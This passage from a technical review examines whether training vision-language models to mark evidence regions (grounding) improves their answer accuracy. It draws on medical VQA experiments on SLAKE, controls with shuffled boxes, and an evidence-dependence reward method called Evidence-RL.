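The medical results are less favorable. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026) tested how well models locate organs and abnormalities, using 418 queries from SLAKE, a radiology dataset. GPT-5.5, tested in July 2026, did best with an average IoU of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for a fixed box in the center of the image. Yet GPT-5.5 correctly answered 80.1% of SLAKE's closed questions, such as yes/no questions.

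They then gave models only the part of the image inside the correct box. On the 589 anatomy questions where this applied, accuracy on closed questions fell for all four models, by 18.0 points for GPT-5.5 (from 84.8% to 66.8%) and by 0.9 points for GPT-5.1.

The paper's title overstates this result. Cropping lowered accuracy, but it also removes the surroundings a model may need to tell left from right or one organ from another. If the model needs those surroundings, the box left out some of the evidence. The crops also look unlike the images the models usually receive, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare them with random crops of the same size.

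Their training experiment does have such a control. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with correct boxes and another with shuffled boxes, using the same questions and answers for both.

| Training | Average IoU | Score on open questions | Accuracy on closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 37.2% | 64.6% |
| Answers only | no boxes | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 0.02 | 80.3% | 79.7% |
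| Answers and correct boxes | 0.39 | 83.0% | 78.4% |

Correct boxes made the model far better at locating things but had little effect on its answers. The copy with correct boxes did better on open questions than the copy with shuffled boxes, and worse on closed questions. A second run with answers only scored 83.0% and 80.1%, so these differences are within the variation between runs. Shrestha and colleagues found something similar six years earlier with much older models, though here the control shows no benefit from either kind of box.

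The model trained on answers alone produced no usable box for any of the 418 queries. When asked to locate something, it replied with text such as "Left Lung." It may still have used the right part of the image, but it could no longer mark that part with a box.

Other studies report that training with boxes improves answers. *CoTBox-TTT* (2025) adapts a medical model at test time, partly by making it locate the evidence consistently. With LLaVA, accuracy on closed VQA-RAD questions rose from 65.1% to 73.2%. The evidence component alone reached 68.0%, and a component that stabilizes the answers reached 70.6%. The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) found that training with boxes improved both locating objects and general perception. Neither comparison includes random boxes, so the gains could come from the extra training rather than the locations.

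### Rewarding dependence on the evidence

*Evidence-RL*, from August 2026, rewards a model for depending on the evidence instead of for marking it. It compares how far the log-probability of an answer falls when a likely evidence region is hidden and when each of three control regions is hidden:

margin = tanh((fall for the evidence region − average fall for the controls) ÷ spread of the control falls)

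reward = answer score × gate + 0.1 × margin

The gate rises from near 0 to near 1 as the margin grows, and it is 0.5 when the margin is zero. In one example, two responses correctly answered "4" to a counting question, so a reward for correctness alone would have treated them the same. The response that relied on what is usual for that kind of vehicle received 0.11, while the one that relied on the picture received 0.78.

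Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 67.1%. The largest gain, from 12.2% to 26.4%, was on FREAK, whose pictures contradict common expectations. The average gain was 11.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B but only 1.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the paper also reports a version trained on the same data with a reward for correct answers only.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Average of nine | VLMsAreBlind | HallusionBench | MMMU |
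|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 46.4% | 47.2% | 66.2% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 61.2% | 72.9% | 57.9% | 36.0% |
| Also rewarded for evidence | 73.8% | 73.1% | 78.1% | 75.7% |

On VLMsAreBlind, a set of simple visual puzzles, nearly all of the gain appeared without the evidence reward. On MMMU, the comparison version lost 30 points, which looks like damage from the training. MMMU alone accounts for about a third of the evidence reward's average advantage. The advantage on the other eight benchmarks still averages 9 points, so something in the reward helped.

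The paper also lacks a comparison with a model trained on random regions in place of the evidence. In the paper's check of its measure, substituting random boxes reduced the average margin from 0.268 to 0.015. This shows that the measure responds to the choice of region, but not that the gains in accuracy depend on that choice.

### When accuracy and grounding rise together

Whether better grounded models answer more accurately largely depends on how often a guess made without the image would be right. Suppose one model always says a hydrant is "red," and two others always answer from the picture, one that identifies colors well and one that identifies them poorly.

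| Accuracy | 90% of hydrants are red | 20% of hydrants are red |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "red" | 90% | 20% |
| Reads the color, right 95% of the time | 95% | 95% |
| Reads the color, right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |

On the first test, a model that reads the image well scores only 5 points higher than one that always gives the usual answer, and a model that reads it poorly scores 10 points lower. On the second test, both score much higher than the one that gives the usual answer. We should therefore expect accuracy to rise with grounding when the usual answer is often wrong and the model can make out the evidence. The usual answer is often wrong on tests with shifted answers or edited pictures, and on GQA-AUG. Infusion's large gains also depended on the model being able to make out the evidence.

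Accuracy can fall when a benchmark rewards guessing. Some ScienceQA questions come with a blank image, including one that asks for the mass of a cement truck. The original model chose 20 tons and got credit. After training with *Evidence-RL*, the model replied that it could not tell from the image, and the benchmark marked it wrong.

Grounding and accuracy should also change independently when training changes only how a model marks its evidence. The correct boxes in the SLAKE experiment had this effect, and CodeV's more relevant crops did not guarantee better answers in general. Even when training makes answers depend more on the relevant region, accuracy can stay the same if the model was already getting those questions right another way. In the retina study, training on covered regions made answers depend much more on the region in question, while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

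Training for accuracy alone can strengthen or weaken grounding. In the medical experiment with shuffled images, accuracy rose slightly, but the model became less sensitive to the image. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), models learning to complete tasks in four simulated environments came to pay more attention to the image and got better at answering visual questions about their surroundings. One plausible reason for the difference is that the answer to a medical question can often be guessed from its wording, while a model acting in an environment needs the image to find out what its last action did.
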